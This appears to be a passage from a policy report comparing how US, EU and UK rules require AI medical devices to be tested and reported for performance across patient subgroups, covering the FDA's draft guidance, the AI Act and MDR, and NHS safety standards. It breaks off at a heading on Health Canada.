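The FDA does not explain the concession in the draft, but there are good practical reasons for it. To find 500 American Indian or Alaska Native patients with the disease through ordinary recruitment, the maker of the Disease X software would have to test about 190,000 people. Recruiting through hospitals that serve those patients would be cheaper, but it takes time and the hospitals have to agree. The FDA lists at least seven kinds of subgroup, each with several categories. If it required statistical power in all of them, some useful devices would arrive years late and others would never be made, and patients in the small groups would also go without them.

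The rule is most lenient for the smallest groups, where evidence is most needed. Groups with few patients in the test set usually have few in the training data too, so the model is most likely to have learned badly for them. The leniency is easier to defend for a group with 15 ill patients than for women or Black patients, whom a company can usually recruit in large numbers. In the example, 680 ill Black patients are enough to estimate sensitivity to within about three percentage points. The FDA could have asked for similar precision in the larger groups and made an exception for the rest, but the draft applies one rule to all of them.

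### Reporting the results

The manufacturer reports the planned subgroup results in the submission, with confidence intervals. The FDA warns that these intervals will be too narrow if the manufacturer counts several scans from one patient as if they came from different patients. This mistake can also make a small subgroup seem much larger than it is.

The labelling should also include some of this information, including performance in important subgroups and limitations too minor for a formal warning. For example, clinicians may want to know that the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of the disease, in case the software suggests that diagnosis.

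For most authorised devices, the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence. It recommends that the summary describe the demographics of the training data, the test data and the intended patients, and explain how the company kept the two datasets independent. It also suggests, but does not require, a model card, which is a short description of a model in a standard layout. A card can list the intended users, the accuracy with confidence intervals, known biases, and any groups the data represent poorly.

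The FDA's sample card for Disease X is a weak model for companies to follow. It gives only the overall accuracy, and the results by race, age, site and equipment are elsewhere in the summary. It includes a warning that performance in patients under 40 may be uncertain because they made up only 10% of the total. But that group would have about 500 ill patients, and the card has no warning about the groups with only 65 and 15 ill patients. The summary also labels the training hospitals A and B and the test hospitals A to E, without making clear whether A and B are the same hospitals in both lists. If they are, part of the testing did not follow the FDA's advice to use different sites for training and testing.

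### What the law requires

The statutory standards are substantial equivalence for a 510(k) device and reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for premarket approval. Neither refers to equal performance across patient groups. By regulation, a device is effective if it gives clinically significant results "in a significant portion of the target population", which need not be everyone. The FDA therefore makes its legal case for subgroup data indirectly, arguing that good results in some groups can mask poor ones in others, and that a device may be unsafe for the groups in which it performs poorly.

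Special controls can make subgroup testing mandatory for a type of device. For example, the FDA's classification order for Caption Health's ejection-fraction software, which followed the De Novo grant of February 2023, requires makers of such software to report results for each "important cohort". The FDA can refuse to clear a similar product if the company reports only a pooled result, because the company has not met a legal requirement. Under the draft guidance alone, the company could try to persuade the reviewer that pooled data were enough.

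The examples of test cohorts in these special controls are clinical and technical, so the manufacturer and the reviewer have to decide whether sex or race matters for the product. The controls also require a result for each cohort, but they don't require the results to be equal.

The FDA can take years to add such rules to the Code of Federal Regulations. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists two that the FDA published on 30 November, almost three years after the classifications were made in December 2023. They cover software that predicts how tissue will respond after ablation, a treatment that destroys diseased tissue, and software that analyses pictures from a camera the patient swallows.

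Congress also tried to influence who takes part in clinical studies. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 requires drug and device companies to send the FDA a diversity action plan before a pivotal study, the main study behind an application. According to Crowell & Moring's *After Trump Executive Orders, FDA Removes Diversity Guidance From Website*, the plan must set enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, and explain the reasons for them and how the company will meet them.

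The duty to submit diversity action plans to the FDA has never taken effect. It applies only to studies that start enrolling at least 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance on the plans, as FDA Law Blog's *Better Late Than Never* (2024) explains. Without that guidance, the FDA cannot demand the plans, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA pulls diversity action plan guidance, other diversity programs after executive order*. The FDA issued a draft in June 2024 and removed it from its website in early 2025, after President Trump's executive orders against diversity programmes. By law, the final version was due by 26 June 2025, according to AJMC's *FDA quietly removes draft guidance on diversity in clinical trials*. In May 2026, The Front Room, a website that collects regulatory documents, still listed the guidance as a draft and recorded the file as missing from the FDA's site in its entry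 on *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations*. If the FDA published the final guidance in December 2026, the duty would cover only studies that start enrolling from about June 2027.

Companies still sent 24 voluntary plans to the FDA's device centre in 2024, according to Medtech Insight's *CDRH Report*. For AI software, the plans might have made little difference, because many companies test their software on stored scans and enrol no one. A company could also meet a plan's enrolment goals without analysing its results by group.

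### Whether the draft will become final

The FDA received 48 comments on the AI draft before the comment period closed in April 2025, according to Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*. Some commenters objected that the draft covers every kind of AI, including simple models. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency will publish if resources permit. That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026 without a final version. The next day the FDA moved the guidance to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, as Taylor reported, and invited comments on that year's list until 30 November.

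The device centre's record suggests that it will act on this draft fairly soon, though that could mean withdrawing it. The centre aims to finalise, withdraw, replace or reopen 80% of its drafts within three years of the end of comments, and it has met that target for the drafts of every fiscal year from 2017 to 2022. For this draft, the three years end in April 2028.

The FDA has published no changes to the references to race, ethnicity, sex and age in its AI draft, which it issued in January 2025, two weeks before the change of administration, but it may not keep them all. In the weeks that followed, the device centre took down a draft on sex and gender differences in device studies, while a broader FDA draft on sex differences stayed online, according to AgencyIQ's *Status check*. The AI draft may be less likely to be changed or withdrawn because it justifies subgroup analysis by safety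 and effectiveness, which the FDA has to judge under any administration.

FDA officials continue to support the use of representative data. Michelle Tarver, who directs the device centre, told a conference in April 2026 that developers have to train AI on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate it in those patients (MedTech Dive, 2026). The draft only recommends both steps. That September, FDA officials advised companies on representative enrolment, according to RAPS's *Convergence*.

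In January 2026 the FDA withdrew *Software as a Medical Device: Clinical Evaluation*, its 2017 guidance on how to show that a program's output is clinically valid. The agency still has final guidance for some types of product, such as computer-aided detection in radiology. But for AI devices in general, the most detailed advice on subgroups is in a document that the FDA has not yet adopted.

### What a reviewer can do about a weak subgroup

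If a subgroup has a poor result or too few patients, the reviewer can ask for more data. The FDA then puts the submission on hold until the manufacturer answers. If the manufacturer can test its software on stored scans, it may be able to add a few hundred cases from another hospital fairly quickly. It can also argue that the existing data are enough.

The FDA holds that poor performance in a subgroup may limit the population for which it authorises a device, so the reviewer can press the manufacturer to narrow the intended use. This works well for age, equipment or type of disease. The Disease X software, for instance, is for patients above 22, although its predicate is for patients 18 and over. Restricting a device by race works badly, because few hospitals would accept a tool they could use only on white patients, and everyone else would be denied whatever benefit it has. Doctors may also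 use an authorised device outside its intended use, so a narrower claim does not fully protect the patients it leaves out.

The FDA could also require the labelling to disclose the performance gap. This takes little effort and lets hospitals check whether the gap appears in their own patients. But it depends on someone reading the label, and a radiologist whose hospital installed the software two years ago may never have seen it. The FDA acknowledges in the draft that telling users about a significant risk in a subpopulation may not be enough to control it.

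Finally, the FDA can refuse the device by finding it not substantially equivalent in a 510(k) review, or by turning down a De Novo request or an application for premarket approval. A clear and serious failure in a large group would justify this. Refusal is harder to justify in a 510(k) review when the predicate has the same gap, or when the predicate's maker never measured the group. It is also harder when the only problem is a wide confidence interval, because the draft allows small subgroups if the manufacturer makes no claim about them. A device with a result as uncertain as the one for Pacific Islanders in the FDA's example would probably reach the market, perhaps with a sentence in the labelling about the uncertainty.

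## Meeting the European Union's device and AI rules

A company that wants to sell an AI clinical tool in the European Union must satisfy the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021. From August 2028, most new tools will also have to comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its requirements for high-risk systems include explicit duties on bias. Both laws are binding, whereas much of what the FDA asks for on subgroups is draft guidance, but neither law sets a minimum performance for any group of patients.

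### What the device regulation already requires

The MDR does not expressly require subgroup testing. A notified body that wants subgroup results has to infer that requirement from the regulation's rules on clinical evaluation, risk management and follow-up after sale.

In a clinical evaluation, the manufacturer collects and assesses clinical data on its device, and it continues to do so for as long as the device is on the market. The evaluation plan must specify the intended patient groups and the conditions for which clinicians should and should not use the device. The manufacturer must have enough evidence to confirm that the device is safe and performs as intended in normal use, and must justify the amount. If a company says its device is for all adults but tested it on nobody over 70, the notified body can object that the evidence does not cover the claim. The notified body has a weaker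 case if the test included patients over 70 but the company reports one figure for everyone, because the MDR does not require the company to break that figure down.

A manufacturer that runs a clinical investigation, a study on human subjects, must describe in its plan how representative the participants are of the target population. Many AI companies instead test their software on stored scans. These tests generally don't count as clinical investigations, so the rule doesn't apply to them.

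The risk management rules give the notified body a stronger argument for bias testing. The manufacturer must identify known and foreseeable hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them as far as possible. Uneven performance across patient groups is a foreseeable hazard for many AI tools. The maker of an app that assesses moles, for example, can hardly estimate the risk of a missed melanoma in dark skin without measuring the app's sensitivity there. Most manufacturers follow the risk management standard ISO 14971, which sets out the steps but lets the manufacturer decide which risks are acceptable.

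After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must keep gathering data on its performance and updating its clinical evaluation, a process called post-market clinical follow-up. For devices in class IIa and above, the manufacturer also writes periodic safety reports, which estimate the size and characteristics of the population using the device. If patients in that population are much older than those in the test data, the manufacturer has a reason to check the device's performance in older patients separately.

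The MDR explicitly allows notified bodies to restrict a device's intended purpose to certain patient groups or to require a specific follow-up study. A notified body could therefore certify a tool that finds lung nodules and require the company to collect more cases from patients with scarred lungs.

A notified body can insist on subgroup results if it has reason to expect a difference. Its own reviewers decide whether to do so, and the several dozen notified bodies may not all take the same view. For class IIa products, notified bodies examine the technical files of only a sample of devices in each category before certifying them, so a company with several similar AI products may obtain its certificate before anyone outside the company has read the clinical evidence for every one.

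### How a device becomes high-risk under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market is the provider. For a medical device, this is normally the manufacturer. A hospital that uses the system is a deployer.

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI device is high-risk if it needs a third-party conformity assessment and the AI is either the device itself or a safety component of it. Under the MDR, a notified body carries out this assessment, and most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs one because it is in class IIa or above. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary of the official guidance, notes that the AI Act does not change the device's class under the MDR.

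Software in class I is not high-risk under this article, because the manufacturer assesses it without a notified body. If the European Commission's proposal to rewrite the MDR's classification rule for software moved a tool down to class I, the tool would no longer need a notified body or be subject to the AI Act's duties on bias. A hospital that builds a tool for its own patients under the MDR's exemption for in-house devices does not need a notified body either, so this article would not make its tool high-risk.

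Annex III of the AI Act classifies some tools as high-risk because of their use, including those that triage emergency patients. The duties for these uses start eight months earlier than those for devices. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026), a Portuguese briefing on the negotiations, notes that some medical devices may fall under Annex III, so the maker of a triage device would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

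### One assessment for both laws

A manufacturer follows a single procedure, the MDR's conformity assessment, in which the notified body also checks the AI Act's requirements. The main guidance is MDCG 2025-6, *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation*, a set of questions and answers issued in June 2025 by the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national device authorities, and the AI Board, its counterpart for the AI Act. According to OpenRegulatory's summary, manufacturers can build the AI Act's controls into their existing quality system, technical documentation and monitoring after sale, as long as they still meet both sets of requirements in full. The guidance carries a notice that its views are not legally binding, and it predates the EU's 2026 changes to the AI Act.

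Those changes came in the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under the AI Act's amended Article 43(3), notified bodies for medical devices "shall have the power to assess the conformity of high-risk AI systems" if the authorities have checked their independence and expertise. These bodies must also apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028, and can use a single application where the device rules allow it.

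In this assessment, the notified body can demand full access to the training, validation and test datasets where necessary. It can also ask the manufacturer for more tests, and if it is not satisfied with the manufacturer's tests, it must run its own where appropriate. A notified body that suspected a difference in sensitivity between men and women could therefore calculate the figure for each sex itself, if the dataset recorded sex. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the manufacturer must retrain the system before applying again.

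### The AI Act's duties, article by article

**Risk management (Article 9).** The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. It must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that it defines beforehand, but it may set the thresholds for all patients together. A notified body has grounds under the article to ask for results in children or frail patients, but the article does not list the groups to test.

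Article 10 of the AI Act, on data governance, contains the central duty on bias. The provider must examine its datasets for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate any it finds. The datasets must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and take account of the setting where it will be used. A tool trained in Finnish university hospitals may need further data before it suits rural clinics in Greece.

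A company probably could not carry out this examination without comparing groups, but the article mainly concerns the data. A company might count the women and men in its dataset, find them balanced and conclude that the data are representative, even though the tool misses more heart attacks in women than in men. A notified body should not accept that count as an examination for bias, because a balanced dataset can still contain a flawed label or a shortcut.

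Annex IV of the AI Act closes much of this gap by requiring the technical documentation that accompanies the application to describe the system's capabilities and limits, including "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom it is intended to be used. This is the clearest demand for subgroup results in either law, but it lets the provider decide which groups count and sets no minimum number of patients. A sensitivity calculated from 15 ill patients, like the figure for Pacific Islanders in the FDA's example, might satisfy the wording while showing very little about the system's accuracy for that group.

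Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions for use given to deployers to state the system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that create risks. The instructions must also describe its performance for specific groups "when appropriate". The technical documentation requirement has no such qualifier, so a manufacturer may have to give its notified body a subgroup result that it leaves out of the instructions. The hospital would then never see that result, because technical files are confidential. A company that omits a known performance gap between groups from the instructions will have trouble arguing that the omission was appropriate.

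The Omnibus may also give national bodies that enforce equality law access to the file. Under the amended Article 77, they can obtain documentation that they need for their work through the market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale. A body investigating complaints about a device could use this power to ask for the subgroup results.

**Human oversight (Article 14).** The provider must design the system so that clinicians can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article does not require subgroup results, but a radiologist who does not know that a tool performs worse in dense breasts cannot watch for that error. A notified body could therefore use the article to press for better instructions.

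**Accuracy and robustness (Article 15).** A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. The article gives no figure, either overall or by group. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become the inputs for later learning. This could happen if a triage tool ranked one group too low, doctors examined those patients less often, and the tool then learned from the resulting lack of diagnoses in that group.

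Providers that breach the high-risk duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower ceilings for smaller firms. A manufacturer can be fined for failing to examine its data for bias. A tool that finds 90% of cancers in one group and 80% in another does not by itself put the manufacturer in breach, but the manufacturer would have to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

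### The missing standards

Harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from European standards bodies, are meant to supply the technical detail of the legal requirements. A manufacturer that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. Standards bodies have been drafting texts on bias, data quality and risk management for the AI Act, but they are well behind schedule. The EU cited this delay, along with the delay in appointing national authorities, as a reason for postponing the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

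The delay affects bias testing because, without a standard, each notified body decides what counts as "sufficiently representative", and two companies with similar products could face different demands. A standard could specify how manufacturers should choose groups, measure differences between them and report the uncertainty. It is unlikely to specify how large a difference is tolerable, since that depends on the disease and on what would happen to patients without the tool.

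The Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards to help manufacturers comply with both the AI Act and product laws such as the MDR. Companies designing a study now for a launch in late 2028 cannot wait for those standards.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It kept medical devices in the AI Act's main regime, although negotiators had considered moving them out, and gave manufacturers another year to comply. According to the text in the Official Journal, the rules for systems "classified as high-risk pursuant to Article 6(1)", which include medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027, the date in the original Act. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that the fixed dates replaced the Commission's initial idea of a conditional trigger.

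A device manufacturer now has to plan around the following dates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission rules limiting AI Act duties that product laws already cover |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the uses in Annex III |
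| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for all high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

The rules due on 2 August 2027 could reduce what manufacturers must show. The new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify where it will limit duties, including those in Articles 9 to 15, because a product law offers "an equivalent or higher level of protection". The limits must not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission could probably remove overlapping rules on quality systems or risk files, but it would struggle to justify removing the examination for bias, because the MDR has no equivalent.

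The high-risk duties apply to devices on sale before 2 August 2028 only if their design changes significantly after that date. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a model by then, it can keep selling that model without further certification "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged". Companies therefore have an incentive to launch before the deadline. This exemption may not last long for AI software, because developers often retrain their models, but it is unclear how large an update counts as significant.

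The exemption is narrower for systems intended for public authorities. Providers and deployers of these systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Many European hospitals are public, but the Omnibus does not specify whether they count as public authorities. If they do, most AI devices in those hospitals will eventually need the bias evidence.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A manufacturer needs to know patients' ethnicity to compare results by ethnic group, but European data protection law restricts the use of this data as one of the "special categories" of personal data, along with health and genetic data. Sex and age are not in these categories, so a company can usually compare results by sex or age with less legal difficulty.

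Article 10(5) of the original AI Act contained an exception for bias testing that would have started only with the high-risk duties. The Omnibus replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, in a part of the Act that already applies. Providers of high-risk systems "may exceptionally process special categories of personal data", but only "to the extent strictly necessary to ensure bias detection and correction". A manufacturer can therefore start preparing its evidence two years before the duty to examine bias begins.

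The provider must meet six conditions:

- The purpose "cannot be effectively fulfilled by processing other data, including synthetic or anonymised data".
- The provider limits re-use and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
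- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and could not use others.

Some of these conditions are hard to apply to medical devices. A company that deletes ethnicity data after correcting a model cannot use those data to check whether the bias returns in the next version. The ban on access by other parties may also conflict with the notified body's power to inspect the test data, and the Omnibus does not explain how to reconcile the two. Some companies may prefer another legal basis, such as patients' explicit consent.

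Article 4a also extends the exception, under the same conditions, to deployers and to providers of AI that is not high-risk. A hospital can now use the exception to check whether a purchased tool works equally well for its own patients. But for these groups, the new text "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction".

The article also does not supply missing data. Hospitals in several European countries do not routinely record ethnicity, so a manufacturer may have to recruit patients who are willing to report theirs, or use a more direct clinical measure. For a tool that reads photographs of skin, measured skin tone is more informative than ethnicity.

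### The dispute over Section B

Annex I of the AI Act sorts product laws into two lists. Products covered by Section A laws, which include the MDR, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Products covered by Section B laws, such as cars and aircraft, can still be classified as high-risk, but almost none of the Act applies to them. Their own product laws are supposed to incorporate corresponding requirements later.

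The Commission's MDR reform proposal of 16 December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, would move medical devices to Section B. Medical Device Network described this as removing devices from the AI Act's high-risk scope. In the separate Omnibus negotiations, the European Parliament's position of 26 March 2026 would have moved the laws in Section A to Section B, IPN reported. The final Omnibus moved only machinery, so the question of medical devices went back to the MDR reform.

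Manufacturers complain mainly of duplication. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, the industry association MedTech Europe gives the example of AI software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Under the MDR, its maker must already demonstrate clinical validity and manage safety throughout the product's life. MedTech Europe argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without making patients safer, and it makes the same argument about continuous glucose monitors.

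Manufacturers also worry about cost and delay. BVMed's *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026), a position paper from the German industry association, warned in March that the system for applying the AI Act to devices was not yet working, because authorities, notified bodies and standards were not in place. The EU has partly conceded this, acknowledging in the Omnibus that compliance was more burdensome than expected. Notified bodies also lack capacity. The European Commission notes in its reform proposal that this shortage, together with stricter rules and unprepared manufacturers, put the supply of some devices at risk. Older devices have until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, to move to the MDR, so notified bodies may face that backlog and the new AI reviews at the same time.

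Opponents of the move fear that the duties would disappear before anything replaced them. *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), from Health Action International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, argued during the Omnibus negotiations that devices would keep the high-risk label without meaningful high-risk obligations. It also argued that the proposed solution, copying the AI Act's requirements into the MDR, would not close the gap. In September 2026, as EU health ministers began a meeting, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing bodies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against using the MDR reform to take devices out of the AI Act. Its members include organisations that earn fees from assessing devices, so they, like manufacturers, have a commercial interest in the outcome.

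The complaint that the AI Act duplicates the MDR is strongest for quality systems, risk files and paperwork. It is weaker for the assessment procedure, because the AI Act already uses the MDR's procedure and notified bodies. It is weakest for bias, because the MDR does not expressly require companies to examine training data for bias or record accuracy by group. A company can demonstrate the clinical validity of cancer software in the whole population without doing either.

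Moving devices to Section B need not weaken these duties. For machinery, the Omnibus requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery law that provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. If the MDR reform included an equally firm instruction and deadline, patients might lose little protection. Without them, the bias duties could lapse for years while officials drafted replacements.

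The reform has considerable support. In April, the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, voted 191 to none, with four abstentions, for an opinion welcoming the proposal to simplify the device rules (EESC, 2026). RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that experts at an industry conference in Barcelona in November called for a more streamlined European framework for AI in healthcare products. As of 25 November, Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Its March vote suggests that many members favour Section B. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had not announced a common position by early December. Both institutions have to agree on a text before the rules change.

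### What a manufacturer must show now and from August 2028

As of December 2026, a manufacturer seeking a new certificate for an AI device must show its notified body that the device is safe and performs as intended in the patients the manufacturer specifies. If unequal performance is a foreseeable hazard, the manufacturer must assess that risk and reduce it as far as possible. In practice, it should submit results broken down by sex, age, disease severity and equipment, and by skin tone or ethnicity where those could affect the output. Omitting these results does not automatically breach the MDR, but the notified body can ask why they are missing. For some older software, no notified body has asked even that, because the manufacturer self-certified it under the previous rules and may keep selling it, on certain conditions, until the end of 2028.

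For a new high-risk device launched from 2 August 2028, the manufacturer must also show how it examined its training, validation and test data for bias and what it did about any bias it found. It must show that the data are representative enough for the intended patients, document the device's accuracy for specific groups, and include those results in the instructions when appropriate. It will not have to show that the device is equally accurate for everyone or reaches a set level of accuracy in any group. If the MDR reform moves devices to Section B before then, these duties will depend on what lawmakers write into the MDR.

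## Meeting the rules in Britain, Canada and elsewhere

Britain's transition out of EU law ended in December 2020, five months before the MDR took effect. Great Britain therefore still regulates devices under rules based on the older EU directives, while Northern Ireland applies the MDR. An AI company that sells to the National Health Service (NHS) in England also has to consider the NHS's own safety standards for health software and the advice that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) gives it on which technologies are worth using.

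### Device law in Great Britain

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which do not explicitly require subgroup results. For devices above class I, the lowest risk class, an approved body (the British counterpart of a notified body) examines the manufacturer's evidence and can ask how the device performs in particular groups. For most class I devices, the manufacturer declares conformity itself and registers the product. Nobody verifies the device's stated purpose at registration, as expert advisers observed in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

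In 2026 the UK government published draft amendments that Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) calls the most significant overhaul of the premarket rules in years. Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform* says they would tighten the rules on claiming equivalence to existing devices, allow predetermined change control plans for software and open a route to market for devices already authorised abroad. The government also consulted on recognising CE-marked devices indefinitely, according to its *Implementation of the future regulations*.

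Under both kinds of recognition, British patients would rely on tests that companies designed for reviewers elsewhere. This could help those patients, since from August 2028 new high-risk devices with a CE mark will need the bias evidence that the EU's AI Act requires. But a test that represents patients in Texas or Bavaria may include few people of South Asian origin, who make up a large share of patients in some English cities.

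### Safety cases and hazard logs

Two NHS standards cover the clinical risks of health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. Because the standards cover health IT in general, they also apply to some AI tools that are not medical devices.

Each standard requires a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that the officer's team asks what could go wrong with each of the product's functions. The team records every hazard in a hazard log, with its possible effect on patients, the measures that control it and the risk that remains. The clinical safety case then sets out the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough to release. A hospital can ask for the manufacturer's documents but must also make its own assessment,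 because its patients, equipment and staff may differ from those the manufacturer had in mind.

Neither standard expressly requires an entry for unequal performance. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law, says in *Meeting your public sector equality duties* only that a DCB0160 risk assessment "could include an assessment for bias". But unequal performance is as foreseeable a hazard under these standards as under the MDR's risk management rules, so a safety officer who left out a known gap would have an incomplete hazard log.

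How the officer words the entry affects how well the log reflects differences between patient groups. Suppose a skin cancer tool misses 5% of melanomas in light skin and 30% in dark skin, and that 10 of every 1,000 melanomas occur in dark skin. The overall miss rate is about 5.3%, so the likelihood rating for a single hazard called "missed melanoma" would barely reflect the gap. With a separate entry for patients with dark skin, the officer would rate the 30% miss rate and might have a dermatologist check every image from those patients.

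The supporting information for NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* states that health bodies must "have regard to" the two standards. This means they have to consider the standards and need a good reason to depart from them. That is weaker than a duty to comply, although NHS England often calls the standards mandatory. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to impose a duty to comply on IT suppliers as well as health bodies, but NHS England has yet to issue those versions.

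Compliance is poor even with the present standards. In a study publicised by the BMJ Group, researchers concluded that NHS organisations in England were "systematically failing to comply". Their survey left out general practice and social care, and because it did not include detailed interviews, it provides little evidence of the reasons for non-compliance.

The review could settle the question about hazard logs. Focus groups told NHS England that the standards lacked requirements on AI governance and digital inclusion. In a consultation that closed on 11 September 2026, NHS England asked whether safety assessments should explicitly include accessibility, either as a requirement or as guidance. It gave the accuracy of pulse oximeters across skin tones as an example of what equal protection involves. It also asked whether the standards should apply to medical devices at all. If they no longer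 do, AI devices could lose this scrutiny just as it becomes more demanding.

### The hospital's equality duty

The Equality Act 2010 gives British hospitals a firmer legal reason to check for bias. It requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination across nine protected characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex. A formal equality impact assessment is not compulsory in England, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission advises public bodies to monitor digital tools for discriminatory outcomes and to be able to show how they considered the risk of discrimination.

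In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty by using facial recognition software without taking reasonable steps to find out whether it was biased by race or sex. The court understood the supplier's commercial reasons for keeping its training data confidential but held that they did not release the police from their own duty. A hospital that bought a diagnostic tool without asking for subgroup results could also be in breach, though the duty would not require it to reject a tool that performed unequally across subgroups.

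### What NICE adds

NICE assesses whether a technology works well enough, and saves enough money or effort, to justify using it in the NHS. Its evidence standards framework for digital health products includes a standard on health inequalities and bias mitigation. NICE also publishes early assessments of promising products that still have limited evidence.

In one of these, from 2025, NICE supported the use of DERM, an AI tool that assesses skin lesions, for three years while the NHS gathered more evidence. NICE identified accuracy in black and brown skin as one of the gaps in the evidence. DERM was already on the market, so device regulation had not closed that gap. NICE can publicise such a gap and ask for data to fill it, but it cannot withdraw a device, and an early assessment does not oblige a hospital to buy one.

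### The 2024 equity review and what followed

Concern about pulse oximeters led the British government to commission an independent review of bias in medical devices, chaired by Margaret Whitehead, a professor of public health at the University of Liverpool. The panel published its final report in March 2024. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, it wanted devices to work to the same high standard for all relevant population groups. This comes close to demanding equal performance, which neither American nor European device law requires.

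HTN's *Department of Health and Social Care shares recommendations to support equity* (2024) reports that eight of the 18 recommendations from the Independent Review of Equity in Medical Devices concerned AI. The panel wanted developers to involve diverse groups in design and manufacturers to be open about the limits of their data. It also wanted the government to fund an academy to teach people about equity in AI devices, give regulators the resources to keep their guidance up to date, and set up a taskforce on the effects of large language models on health equity. The review described the evidence that AI bias had harmed patients as "patchy, though indicative", so its case rested partly on preventing harm that nobody had yet measured.

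The government backed all the recommendations, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *UK government backs all recommendations made following review of bias*. Healthcare Leader reported that the government committed to working with partners to improve the transparency of AI data. It did not promise a law requiring subgroup results, and British device law still did not require them in late 2026. Most of the later work on AI devices has consisted of trials, consultations and more recommendations.

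The main trials took place in the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where the MHRA works with companies to see how the existing rules fit their products. The second phase began in April 2025 with seven products, including DeepX AI, which triages skin lesions. The company and the MHRA considered how to monitor such a tool across skin tones when British data contain few patients with dark skin, and whether a change control plan could let the company retrain the model once it found a gap. They also discussed using foreign or synthetic data, and how to improve results for one group without worsening them for another.

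DeepX AI took part only in simulation workshops, so the Airlock did not measure how well the tool works in any skin tone. The questions about data also remain open. Drawing on the exercise, the MHRA recommends that manufacturers document which groups their data under-represent and specify how they will deal with this after the device goes on sale. It also recommends that the monitoring plan cover subgroup performance where it is clinically relevant, and that approved bodies assess whether the test data represent the intended setting. However, the MHRA says on its *AI Airlock* page that the programme's reports "do not constitute formal guidance". On 6 October 2026 it announced a third phase, which concentrates on monitoring devices in use.

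The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which the MHRA had set up a year earlier, published its recommendations that September. It proposed staged authorisation, in which a new model would first be used under close supervision and receive fuller permission once it had proved safe. It also recommended continuous monitoring, a public source of safety information on individual AI devices and stronger enforcement powers, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the commission considers health equity a critical part of safety and performance, and thinks some self-declared class I products may need outside scrutiny before use.

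Staged authorisation could produce much better subgroup evidence than a test on stored scans if the first hospitals treat a broad mix of patients. The commission suggests starting with providers that can show they are ready for AI. Those may well be large teaching hospitals, so a model could gain full authorisation based on evidence from patients unlike those in a small district hospital. The government has not yet responded to the recommendations.

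### Health Canada's guidance

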